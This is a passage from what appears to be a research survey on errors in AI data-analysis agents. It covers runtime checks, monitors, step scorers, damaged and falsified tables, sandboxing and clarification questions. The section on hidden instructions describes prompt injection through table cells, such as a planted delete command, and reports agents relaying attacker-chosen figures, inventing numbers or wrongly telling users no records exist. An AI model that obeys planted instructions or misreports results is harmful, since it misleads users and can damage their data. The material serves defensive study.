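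Suppose the agent now submits a query with the condition `country = 'United States'`, and the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". The query would run and find no rows. RADAR can reject it beforehand, but only if Probe has already returned a complete list of the column's values. Let d be the number of distinct values in the column, leaving out missing ones, L the list that Probe returned, and τ the largest number of values that RADAR will list in full. The list is complete when

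0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

A list with no repeats is complete if its length equals d, the number of distinct values in the column. Here d is 2 and the list has two different entries, so "United States" can't be anywhere in the column. The runtime rejects the query and returns the two values, and the agent can change its condition to "USA". If the agent had looked only at the first 20 rows, the runtime would let the query run, because "United States" might first appear in row 21.

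Rejecting a filter because its value is missing from the column is more careful than discarding every program that returns nothing, but it can still reject a correct query. If someone asks how many customers are in Mexico and there are none, the correct filter names a value that the column lacks. The agent can still answer "none" from the list of values, provided it does not respond to the rejection by substituting another country. The check also doesn't help if the column contains both "US" and "USA" and the agent filters for only one.

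Another of RADAR's rules concerns joins. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side. A different agent joined the two tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the database paired every row of one with every row of the other. The result was a tidy table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless. RADAR rejected the same operation before it ran, because both inputs had several rows and the query had no pairing condition. The agent RADAR was checking then had to add a condition or declare that it wanted every combination, and it paired the entries by rank.

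RADAR also rejects column names that don't appear in any of the inputs, and it checks that the submitted answer has the declared type. If a filter or join passes the checks but returns no rows, the runtime inspects the values and join keys, attaches a diagnosis, and lets the agent decide what to do.

The checks have gaps. RADAR skips a check when it cannot interpret the SQL or lacks the evidence. The rules for filters and joins apply only to SQL, so if the agent merges the two rankings in Python, the runtime records the code and its output but cannot check the pairing condition. RADAR can also have a model repair SQL that crashes, and it rejects a repair that reads different data sources. A repair that turned unreadable prices into missing values would pass because it reads the same table.

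### Fewer silent errors, mostly of one kind

The researchers tested RADAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench, DABstep and DA-Code (a set of data-science coding tasks). All the systems in the main comparison used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The researchers also audited the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that already has a model verify its plans and results as it works. Of 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8%) were silent errors. On the same tasks, RADAR made 289 such errors, 28.6% fewer, and failed to deliver an answer in 24 cases, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it leaves out silent errors in answers that earned partial credit.

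The reduction was very uneven. As shares of the results that each system delivered, the errors were:

| Silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| All kinds | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Transformation errors, such as the 25-row join, account for almost two thirds of the fall. Errors of scope or selection, where the agent uses the wrong rows, period or source, fell only from about 171 runs with DS-STAR to about 161 with RADAR, so their share of silent errors rose from 42% to 56%. Some of them probably resemble the "United States" case, but many must come from misreading the question, which RADAR deliberately leaves the model to interpret.

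Removing parts of the system shows where the improvement came from:

| System | KramaBench | DA-Code | DABstep | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 72.3 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 289 |
| RADAR without runtime checks | 64.6 | 50.6 | 42.2 | 377 |
| RADAR without initial exploration | 61.6 | 48.9 | 44.2 | 409 |
| DS-STAR | 48.4 | 46.4 | 32.9 | 405 |

The initial exploration finds relevant passages and rows before the analysis starts, and records where they came from and how much of each file the system has inspected. Without it, RADAR made as many silent errors as DS-STAR, even with the runtime checks on. Showing the agent more of the data therefore prevented at least as many errors as checking its operations. The version without runtime checks also lacked feedback and automatic repair, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rejection rules.

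On DABstep, RADAR solved 47.1% of the 378 hard tasks, against 22.8% for DS-STAR. On the 72 easy tasks it solved 80.6%, against 86.1% for DS-STAR, a difference of four tasks that could be chance. Extra checking can do harm when the first attempt is usually right. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) tested an agent system with and without a language model that criticizes its plans. On 100 simple database questions, the system scored 61% with the critic and 68% without. The critic raised unlikely problems, such as empty filter results, and the rewrites meant to guard against them introduced new errors. Three repeated runs with the same model scored 60%, 60% and 64%, so the seven-point gap is larger than the usual variation.

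RADAR also beat the best competing system on KramaBench when both used other models. It scored 73.8 against 61.0 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and 46.0 against 35.9 with the older GPT-4.1-mini. The audit of silent errors, however, covers only the DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs.

### Row counts and missing values

Khurana's system also has a monitor that uses fixed rules instead of a model. After each operation it compares the new table with the old one:

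| Change | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Rows lost | 30% or more | 90% or more |
| Rows gained | 500% or more | none |
| Rise in the share of missing values | 20 percentage points or more | none |

In one task the agent had to average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no column headers, so pandas read the first row of measurements in each as headers. The agent then merged the files on the wrong columns, which produced 260 times as many rows without raising an error. During a trial on 100 rows, the monitor flagged the expansion and a 45-point rise in missing values in the join column. A separate component traced both to the merge, the system rewrote the step to allow for missing headers, and the next attempt succeeded. The monitoring itself took a fraction of a second and required no model calls.

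A proportional threshold works best on mistakes that greatly increase the number of rows. In the join from the comparison of SQL and pandas, 200 orders without a customer number each match 50 customer rows without one. If there are 5,000 orders and the other 4,800 match once each, the merged table has 14,800 rows. That is about three times as many as before, so there is no warning, although 10,000 of the rows are false matches. Joining two top-three rankings without a pairing condition gives nine rows, which also triggers no warning. RADAR's rule would catch the mistake in rankings of any size because it checks for the missing condition rather than for extra rows.

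Missing values pose the same difficulty. The program described earlier turned the price "1,200" into a missing value, and the monitor would flag this because it was one entry in three. In a column of 10,000 prices, 500 entries with commas would raise the missing share by only five percentage points, even if they were the 500 largest prices. Scientific files also often record "no measurement" as a placeholder number such as 9999.99, which doesn't count as missing. In Khurana's tests on KramaBench, 18 failures came from agents averaging such placeholders with the real data.

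Correct operations can also set off an alarm. Reducing 8,760 hourly measurements to 12 monthly averages removes 99.9% of the rows, well past the critical threshold. Khurana chose 30% as a compromise between catching bad filters and avoiding false alarms on legitimate summaries, and tuned the thresholds on 30 tasks. Khurana did not measure how often the monitor raised false alarms or how much it contributed to the system's scores.

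False alarms accumulate in a long analysis. If a check wrongly flags 1% of correct operations, independently each time, an agent that performs 30 operations has a 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> = 26% chance of at least one false alarm. It is better to state what each operation should do to the table. For example, a monthly summary of one year should have 12 rows. A left join, which keeps every row of the first table, should leave the row count unchanged if each key occurs once in the second. Khurana's system does something similar with "schema contracts", in which a model specifies whether each step should return fewer rows, more rows or the same number.

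These checks would still miss the error involving the 184 eyes, which only someone who knew the correct count would notice. If the agent selected the eyes from the study's 7,802 in one step, the correct filter would remove 23.4% of the rows and the wrong one 25.7%. Both percentages are below the warning threshold, and both filters satisfy a contract that requires only that the output have fewer rows than the input.

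### Warning the agent or stopping it

Because a check can be wrong, it may seem safer to warn the agent and let it decide. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that warnings had very little effect. Their agents requested counts from an online catalogue that sometimes ignored part of the request and returned too large a number. The harness tested each count with extra requests. For a single condition C, the test was

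N(C) + N(not C) = N(all)

Averaged over seven models, 74.0% of answers were wrong without any check and 70.1% with a warning. When the harness withheld a count that had failed the test, 1.7% were wrong, and accuracy on requests without a fault was unchanged at 84.9%. After a warning, the agents' stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the problem, so the agents had not simply missed the warnings. Withholding the count didn't help the agents find the right one, though, and most reported that they could not determine it.

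These results concern counts from online services, and it is unclear whether agents ignore warnings about their own tables as often. The harness blocked a result only if it failed a test that every correct service should pass. It only warned the agent if the result broke a pattern learned from past responses, which can have exceptions. Similarly, RADAR rejects a filter value that is missing from a complete list, but not one that is missing from a preview.

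Even an exact test depends on the rules of the language. In the table of three customers, SQL counts one customer whose plan is "trial" and one whose plan is not, and leaves out the customer whose plan is missing. The counts add up to 2 instead of 3, so the test fails although the database did nothing wrong. This false alarm is useful because it reveals the missing plan. pandas counts the missing plan as not "trial", so the counts add up to 3 and the test passes.

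### Scoring each step with a model

Rules cover only the mistakes someone anticipated. A process reward model, trained to score each step of a piece of work, could in principle cover the rest. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) first tried three such models built for mathematics and general reasoning. Each chose among up to 16 attempts at selected DABstep tasks, and none did better than a majority vote.

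The models made two kinds of mistake. They gave low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error and correcting it, and high scores to code that ran but did the wrong thing. In one case, an agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map and saved the image, but the image did not show the zone. A model that reads only the code and the message "successfully saved" cannot detect that the zone is missing.

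DataPRM is a scorer that can run code on the data before it scores a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can recover from and 0 for one that it can't. An attempt with a corrected typo might score 1, 0.5, 1, 1, which averages 0.875, while an attempt with a bad join might score 1, 1, 0, 1, which averages 0.75. The sound attempt therefore ranks higher. If the only scores were 0 and 1, both errors would score 0 and the attempts would tie.

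In longer analyses, however, averaging can rank a failed attempt above a correct one. With 12 steps, an attempt with one fatal error averages 11/12, or 0.917, while a correct attempt with three corrected typos averages 10.5/12, or 0.875. Ranking attempts by their lowest step score would avoid this, but then one mistakenly low score could cause a good analysis to be rejected.

These are the results on all 450 DABstep tasks when each method chose from 16 attempts:

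| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| Mathematics scorer (72 billion parameters) | 29.11% |
| Majority vote | 38.00% |
| The large model that made the attempts, scoring its own steps | 39.77% |
| DataPRM without code or the middle score | 38.89% |
| DataPRM without the middle score | 39.77% |
| DataPRM (4 billion parameters) | 40.89% |

DataPRM leads majority voting by 13 tasks. With 16 attempts, access to the data added only four tasks and the middle score added five, although Qiu and colleagues describe access as critical. With four attempts, access added more, about 13 tasks. The mathematics scorer got worse as the number of attempts rose from 8 to 16, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong attempt that the scorer overrates.

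The training labels also limit DataPRM. Another language model scored the more than 7,000 training examples, and when people checked 100 of its scores, 86 were correct. If that model misread a question in the same way as the agent, DataPRM would learn to approve the misreading. Scoring also takes more computation than counting rows. DataPRM used about 21,000 tokens per check, three times as many as a scorer that runs no code.

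### Errors that leave no trace

A bad join changes the number of rows, and a filter for a value that doesn't exist returns nothing. Using the wrong definition of revenue leaves no such evidence. For example, if an agent adds up sales before refunds but the company reports revenue after refunds, the column exists, its values are in a normal range and no rows are missing.

| Mistake | Trace in the data | What can detect it |
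|---|---|---|
| Join without a pairing condition | too many rows | a rule about joins or row counts |
| Filter for "United States" | value absent from the column | a complete list of values |
| Prices with commas become missing | more missing values | a missing-value threshold, if there are enough of them |
| 9999.99 averaged as a measurement | values outside the normal range | a range limit, if someone has set one |
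| Calendar year instead of fiscal year | none | a written definition |
| Revenue before refunds instead of after | none | a written definition |

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) measured what structural checks miss. Its system, QueryProof, works from a semantic layer, a file that defines a company's business terms. Before a query runs, QueryProof checks its tables, columns and joins. Afterwards, it checks that the query applied the filters and period the definition requires, and that the result is not empty or impossible.

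The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, though the true rate of rejecting correct queries could still be up to about 2%. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on a second set of questions. On the final test, QueryProof returned 37 answers. All 24 answers to questions with one clear meaning and enough data were correct. The other 13 were for questions that were ambiguous or that the data could not answer, and all 13 had passed every check.

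A semantic layer turns some errors of meaning into structural ones. If its file defines revenue as excluding trial accounts, a program can check that the query has that filter. If the file defines two kinds of revenue, a program can flag "revenue" as ambiguous without using a model. But both sets of checks rely on the same file, so they miss wrong definitions and ambiguous terms that the file defines only once. Lee alone built the two synthetic databases, the rules and the questions. Before the test, Lee removed some phrases from the system's word list that could only have come from the test questions. No test question involved two defined metrics, so the test didn't measure how well the rule for "revenue" works.

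Synthesis tools such as Morpheus reject an operation if it contradicts known facts, even when nobody knows the right program. The same reasoning works for agents if the facts are complete and the agent states its operations in a form that software can check. In synthesis tools, the user also specifies the result, so a program that meets every condition is at least consistent with what the user wanted. Checks on an agent don't provide this assurance, because they compare its operations with the data and not with the user's intention. The facts can also go out of date between steps. Suppose an agent lists the countries in a table as "USA" and "Canada", and a later block of Python changes "USA" to "United States" but keeps the table's name. A check that still used the old list would reject a filter for "United States" and accept one for "USA", which no longer matches any rows.

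## Corrupted data, hostile data and unsafe code

Even an up-to-date list of a column's values does not show whether the values are right. An income of 9999 may be a real amount or a code for "unknown". Most semantic-parsing benchmarks avoid this problem because they use fairly clean tables that nobody has tampered with. Their programs are also queries that only read data. Data agents often work on uncleaned files that outsiders can sometimes edit, and they run Python code, which can do much more than read a table.

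### Damaged tables

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy falls when a table is damaged. It is unrelated to the runtime of the same name in *Fail Loudly*. The benchmark has 2,980 pairs of a table and a question. Experts collected clean public tables with 53 questions about them, then wrote programs that damage up to 10% of a table's rows in one of five ways. The damage always affects the answer, so a program that ignores it fails. The reference answer comes from a repaired copy of the table.

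These are the shares of correct answers on a subset of 313 pairs, for models that could run Python:

| Damage | Example | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 84.9% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Missing values | a blank distance | 50.9% | 73.6% | 37.7% | 35.8% |
| Bad values | a taxi fare of −1.00 | 54.7% | 54.7% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Outliers | a resting heart rate of 220 | 83.3% | 64.6% | 60.4% | 31.2% |
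| Mixed formats | "22 lbs" and "22 pounds" | 79.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 54.7% |
| Contradictions | a ride that ends before it starts | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 25.0% |

In their introduction, Gu and colleagues report a 59% fall for o4-mini, but that figure matches only the result for contradictions. The model's average fall across the five kinds of damage was about 62%.

The models' instructions listed all five kinds of damage. Few users would include such a list, so accuracy in ordinary use could be lower. The benchmark also leaves out damage that an analyst could reasonably repair in more than one way.

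Contradictions are hard to find because each cell looks fine on its own. Repairing a value is also harder than dropping its row. o4-mini succeeded 67.6% of the time when the right response was to drop a row, but 44.8% of the time when it had to work out the correct value from other cells, such as a body mass index from height and weight. Gu and colleagues noticed that agents often applied a routine step, such as dropping every row with a missing value, without necessarily identifying what was wrong.

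### A placeholder in an average

Suppose three taxi fares are 18.50, 25.00 and 28.75, and the meter fails on the third ride, so the system records −999. The average of the column is

(18.50 + 25.00 − 999) / 3 = −318.50

That figure is obviously wrong, but the error is harder to spot in a larger file. If 999 rides average 24.00 and one more is recorded as −999, the average of all 1,000 is 22.98, which is a plausible fare but about a dollar too low. A smaller placeholder can also produce a plausible but wrong average in a small table. Recording −1.00 for the third ride, for example, gives an average of 14.17.

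The code raises no exception, and converting the column to numbers does not help, because −999 is already a number. A monitor that counts rows and missing values would not flag it either, just as it would not flag the 9999.99 in scientific files.

A range limit would catch the −999, but a general rule for removing placeholders is riskier. In a constructed example from *Reading the Data Back* (2026), an automatic clean-up treats 100 as a placeholder and removes it from a column of counts whose genuine values are 0, 50 and 100. The column then appears to have only two possible values. The paper's safer version drops a value only if the data's documentation lists it as a placeholder.

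### Finding an error and repairing it

Newer models have not solved the problem. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the same 313 pairs, which include clean tables. Using code, GPT-5 Mini answered 56.9% correctly and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 59.7%. The older o4-mini's published rates work out to about 68% for the same mix. This does not show that models have got worse, because none of the five is among the strongest models of 2026 and the settings may differ.

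The researchers also separated finding an error from dealing with it. People reviewed 154 of the damaged tables and agreed on the errors and repairs. The models then answered from the original table, from a copy that marked each relevant error, or from a repaired copy:

| Model with code | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
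| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Most of the difficulty is therefore in deciding what to do about an error. The marks may have made the task harder in one way, by turning numbers into text that the program had to parse. Even so, a warning that a column "contains invalid values" is unlikely to be enough on its own.

Whether a model finds errors in a table depends partly on where the damaged rows are. Inspecting tables without code, GPT-5 Mini found every relevant error in 43.9% of cases when the damaged rows were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Zhang and colleagues had models inspect five shuffled copies of each table and gave them detailed repair instructions. This raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points, although the smallest gain, GPT-5 Mini's, could be chance. The method also produced many false alarms. On 13 tables with no errors that mattered to the question,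 Qwen Plus's five inspections flagged at least 10% of the rows.

Some damage cannot be repaired from the table alone. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a response to such a table as correct if it identifies the problem instead of giving a number, and gives half credit to answers that mention the problem but guess anyway. GPT-5.5 scored highest of eight models, at 24.21%. The average score across all the models was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when the data contradicted itself, for example because two different columns had the same header. Some agents may not have seen the identical headers, because pandas renames the second one when it reads a CSV file.

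### False results from working tools

An agent can also receive a wrong result from a sound table, perhaps because a saved summary is out of date or a conversion has a bug. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduced *ToxicBench*, a benchmark that runs each task in two environments. In the clean one, the agent receives the tool's real output. In the other, a layer between the tool and the agent alters the output but leaves the source table unchanged. For example, the top store's revenue of $450,000 appears beside the wrong store's name. The amount is right, so checking whether it is plausible would not reveal the error, but the agent can still find the correct store in the original rows.

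On 118 tasks with a GPT model, success fell from between 92% and 99% to between 59% and 67%, depending on the harness. Tao and Yin also counted how often agents adopted the false result without noting a problem or running a fresh check. The rates below cover only runs in which an altered result reached the agent:

| Model | Harness | Altered numbers | Altered labels or meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
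| GPT-5.4-mini | LangGraph | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | smolagents | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | AutoGen | 55% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | LangGraph | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | smolagents | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | AutoGen | 17% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | LangGraph | 68% | 21% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | smolagents | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | AutoGen | 24% | 25% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in every harness for both kinds of alteration, but the harness also made a large difference.

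Running the whole task again and keeping the second answer was the most effective remedy. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on altered tasks from 89% to 100%. Having the second run check the first answer gave 90%, and adding a checklist of units, filters and labels gave 97%. The second attempt roughly doubled the running time.

However, the test favoured second attempts, because the layer altered only the first suitable output and later calls returned true data. When Tao and Yin made the alterations recur, agents adopted a false result after checking it in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned altered data. A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the evidence: with true data in the second stage, all 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews succeeded, but when every relevant field was still false, none did. A second attempt or review therefore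 helps only if the agent reads from a source that the fault has not reached, such as the underlying records instead of an outdated summary.

Tao and Yin used mostly tiny, artificial tables and inserted the errors themselves. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures in live commercial data services. In one people-search service, a search for the job level `vp` found 28,417 people, while `vice_president` found none and produced no error message. The service also ignored a company-size range written with a hyphen instead of a comma, and returned the same 160,884 records as a search with no range.

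Li and colleagues then gave agents ordinary tasks on such services. The agents noticed the failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Adding the accepted terms to the machine-readable description of the service cut failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company whose platform carried the calls. An agent can also run a search with and without a filter and compare the counts. If they match, the service may have ignored the filter, or every record may satisfy it.

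### Instructions hidden in data

Database software can keep commands separate from values, so that a customer's name never runs as code. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of the table as one stretch of text, and it may act on a sentence from any of them. Prompt injection is the use of untrusted text to change what a model does. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes a product description in which a merchant has written a command to delete a table. An agent summarizing the products may read the command and carry it out, and the user may never see the cell that contained it.

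The harm depends on what the agent's code can access. A query through a read-only connection can return the wrong rows or overload the database, but it can't delete anything. Python code runs with all the rights of the process that started it. Unless restricted, it can open other files on the machine, including those that store passwords, and send their contents over the network.

PandasAI is a library that answers questions about tables by generating and running code. CERT/CC (2025), which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that versions up to 2.4.3 ran whatever code the model produced, so anyone who could enter a question could make the system run Python of their choosing. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The developer added new security settings, but CERT/CC says users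 must choose suitable ones. Databases can be just as exposed. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) examines a chatbot whose database connection allowed any kind of statement on every table, although its users were outsiders with no database access of their own.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-source data agents and two commercial ones, from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. Some attacks came through a user's questions and others through planted data. The Databricks agent blocked nearly every attempt to make it take an unauthorized action. But with two kinds of misleading evidence, both commercial agents reported a figure close to the attacker's in at least 80% of tests. The paper also tested one of the open-source agents with four models. Different attacks worked on different models, but no model stopped them all.

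One defence is to have the model write code from the question and column descriptions without seeing the stored values. Instructions in cells then can't reach the model, but the agent can't discover that Greece appears as "GRE" or that a fare is −999. It also can't read its results, which agents usually do to revise their code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), for example, describes an agent that keeps revising its SQL and Python until the results seem sufficient. A compromise is to show the model numbers, dates and summaries but restrict free text, since a value such as −999 can't contain a command.

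### Limiting what the code can do

Because a model may follow a hidden instruction or just make a mistake, the safest limits are ones that the surrounding software enforces whatever the model writes:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated execution | access to the host machine's files and programs | harm to anything inside the isolated environment |
| Read-only access | changes to stored records | reading records that the user should not see |
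| No network | sending data out or downloading code | disclosure through the answer itself |
| Resource limits | runaway queries and loops | quick programs that do harm |
| Restricted libraries | common routes to files and system functions | routes that the list misses |

Isolation usually means running the code in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files. The open-source agent DB-GPT used one. In Wang and colleagues' tests of unauthorized actions, 11.3% of the attacks on DB-GPT affected the container, but none reached the host machine. For the other three open-source agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% of attacks reached the host.

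The database account's permissions have to enforce read-only access, because the model may ignore an instruction in the prompt. The account should also have no more rights than the person asking. Even then, an agent can reveal one person's salary by combining several permitted averages, and checking each query separately would miss this. Cutting off network access does not prevent it either, since the agent reveals the salary in its reply.

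Resource limits protect against mistakes as well as attacks. In one test, an agent joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without specifying how to match their rows, which would produce about 190 trillion rows. The agent was unresponsive for 30 minutes because its software could not cancel an individual query. The limit has to apply to the running query, because a limit on the conversation would not have helped.

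Restricting libraries is the weakest of the five on its own, because Python code can reach the same function in many ways. It also blocks harmless work. The safety checker in Necula's test on official statistics rejected 15 programs for importing one standard module. A list of permitted libraries is therefore best used on code that also runs inside a container.

These defences don't make the answer correct. In a container with no network and a read-only copy of the data, the agent still calculates an average of 22.98 for the 1,000 fares. If someone has planted a note saying that all revenue figures must be multiplied by 1.5, the agent can follow it without violating any of the container's restrictions.

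Semantic-parsing benchmarks rest on the assumption that running a program leaves the data unchanged. This assumption fails in a Python session that keeps its variables, but it holds for an agent's SQL if the database blocks changes. The benchmarks also depend on each cell containing only a true value, which isn't the case when −999 stands for a missing fare or a product description contains a command. When an agent works in steps, the source of such text can become harder to trace. For example, an agent that copies a customer's comment into its working notes at step three may treat it as its own conclusion at step nine. In each of the four open-source agents, between 8% and 19% of the attempts at unauthorized action had effects that lasted into later turns.

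## Asking the user, withholding answers and human review

A manager who asks for the "top customers" may mean those who spend the most or those who order most often, and no check on the data can show which. An agent that cannot tell can ask, decline to answer, or pass its work to someone who knows the business. Each option takes up a person's time, so it matters how much each improves accuracy.

### Choosing what to ask

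In programming by example, a few examples always fit many programs. Interactive synthesis keeps the programs that fit and asks the user a question on which they disagree. TiCoder, the system that Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, does this with code from a language model. Like CodeT, it runs every generated program on every generated test, but it then asks the user about the test that divides the programs most evenly. If G⁺ is the set of programs that pass test t and G⁻ the set that fail it, the test's score is

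s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)

A score of 1 means the programs split evenly, and 0 means they all agree. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer.

Suppose an agent has written ten programs that list the top customers. Four rank customers by number of orders and six by revenue. Of those six, three subtract refunds and three do not. The agent could ask either of these questions:

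| Question | Programs that imply "yes" | Programs that imply "no" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a customer with 2 orders worth 900 rank above one with 9 orders worth 450? | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Should a customer with 3 orders worth 900 and refunds of 400 rank above one with 2 orders worth 600 and no refunds? | 7 | 3 | 0.43 |

The first question has the higher score, so the agent asks it first. If the manager says yes, the six revenue programs remain, and the second question now splits them into two groups of three. Two answers are enough to settle what the manager meant.

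*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) instead ranks questions by expected information gain, which is largest for the question whose answer is hardest to predict. If all ten programs are equally likely, the first question is worth 0.97 bits and the second 0.88, so the order stays the same.

A question can also offer more than two answers. Socrates, a tool by Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, groups programs by what they do and describes up to four groups in words. It rates a question by the share of programs that even the least helpful answer would eliminate:

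1 − max |H<sub>i</sub>| / |H|

Here H is the set of candidate programs and H<sub>i</sub> is the group that matches answer i. If the agent offers "number of orders", "sales before refunds" and "sales after refunds", the groups have four, three and three programs. Any answer eliminates at least 60% of the candidates, compared with at least 40% for the first yes-or-no question, and the manager answers only once.

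These methods can consider an interpretation of the request only if at least one candidate program implements it. If all ten programs rank customers by revenue before refunds, every question scores 0, and the manager never learns that the ranking could have used revenue after refunds. Voting among candidates fails in the same situation. Socrates found the intended program in all 157 of its test tasks, but the starting set always contained that program and the simulated user always answered correctly.

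Real users make mistakes, and one wrong answer eliminates the right program. Barnaby and colleagues measured how often 18 computer science students answered correctly. On table transformations, the students chose the right description 93.8% of the time and took about a minute. When they typed the output table for a given input, they were right 86.7% of the time and took 99 seconds. If mistakes are independent, a user who is right 93.8% of the time will answer three questions in a row correctly about 82.5% of the time.

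### Whether agents notice the ambiguity

An agent has to notice that a request is unclear before it can ask for clarification. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) modified 51 tasks in which an agent trains a model to predict one column of a table. They renamed that column `val_1` or `val_2` and added a decoy under the other name, with the same distribution of values. In a task about bicycle rentals, for example, they told the agent to predict "value" instead of "count". Nothing in the request or the data shows which column is right.

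| Agent's model | Score, clear task | Score, unclear task | Score, unclear task with one question | Wrong column | Wrong column with one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

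An agent that guesses will pick the wrong column about half the time, so the wrong-column rates are a poor measure of skill. More importantly, at most 4% of the agents' final answers pointed out the choice of column in a way that would have let a user change it, even when the agent had noted the ambiguity while working.

When each agent could ask one question of up to 50 words, the agents recovered between 60% and 89% of the score they had lost. They would probably recover less in practice, because the questions went to a second model that knew the right column and always answered truthfully.

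Whether the agents asked at the right time depended heavily on their instructions. Under a cautious instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for clarification on 94% of the unclear tasks and none of the clear ones. But in a second set of 61 tasks, where the request did not say how the predictions would be scored, GPT-5.4 never asked under the cautious instruction, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5% of the unclear tasks. The difference may be because two columns with odd names are easy to spot in a table, while nothing in the table shows that a scoring rule is missing. A missing definition of "top" is more like the missing scoring rule.

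A more permissive instruction made the agents ask more often, but they also asked about tasks that were already clear. In the first set of tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style. A user who gets many such questions may stop reading them.

### Conversations with simulated users

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested longer conversations. Its 600 database tasks average about four ambiguities each, which a simulated user can resolve. Each task also has a follow-up request that appears only after the model completes the first part. In a fixed conversation, the best of seven models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, completed both parts of 16.3% of tasks. When the models could choose their own actions, GPT-5 did best, with 17.0%. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

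GPT-5 completed the first part of only 14.5% of tasks in the fixed conversation, the lowest rate of the seven models. Its success rate rose substantially when the researchers gave it the clarifications that two other models had obtained. Since it could write the SQL once it had the right information, much of its difficulty was in asking for that information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved steadily as the researchers allowed it more turns.

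A simulated user can give away part of the solution, as the oracle in BIRD-Python may have done. Huo and colleagues found that ordinary simulators failed to decline up to 67.4% of the questions they should have declined, such as requests for the reference query. They reduced this to as little as 2.7% by having the simulator first classify each question as one to answer or one to refuse.

Researchers deliberately added most of the ambiguities in both of these benchmarks. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues) instead draws 1,420 problems from published analyses, which often leave out details. For example, one article reports a correlation of −0.1259 between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films without defining "low-budget". A language model rewrote the analysis code until its result matched the article's, and the matching code used a threshold of $1,000,000. The simulated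 user gives this figure to any agent that asks.

This is a sensible way to recover missing details, but it can find a spurious program, because a different threshold combined with different data cleaning might produce the same correlation. The agent would then receive a definition that differs from the article's, and the benchmark would mark its answer correct. People checked 275 of the problems and found that 92.7% needed no correction.

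### Answering fewer questions

If nobody is available to answer the agent's question, the agent can withhold its result. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 54 right. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%. Its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is 6/60, or 10%. A system usually controls both by answering only when a confidence score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if answers with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

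Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) measures the value of a system with C right answers and E wrong ones out of N questions as

U = ((1 − τ)C − τE) / N

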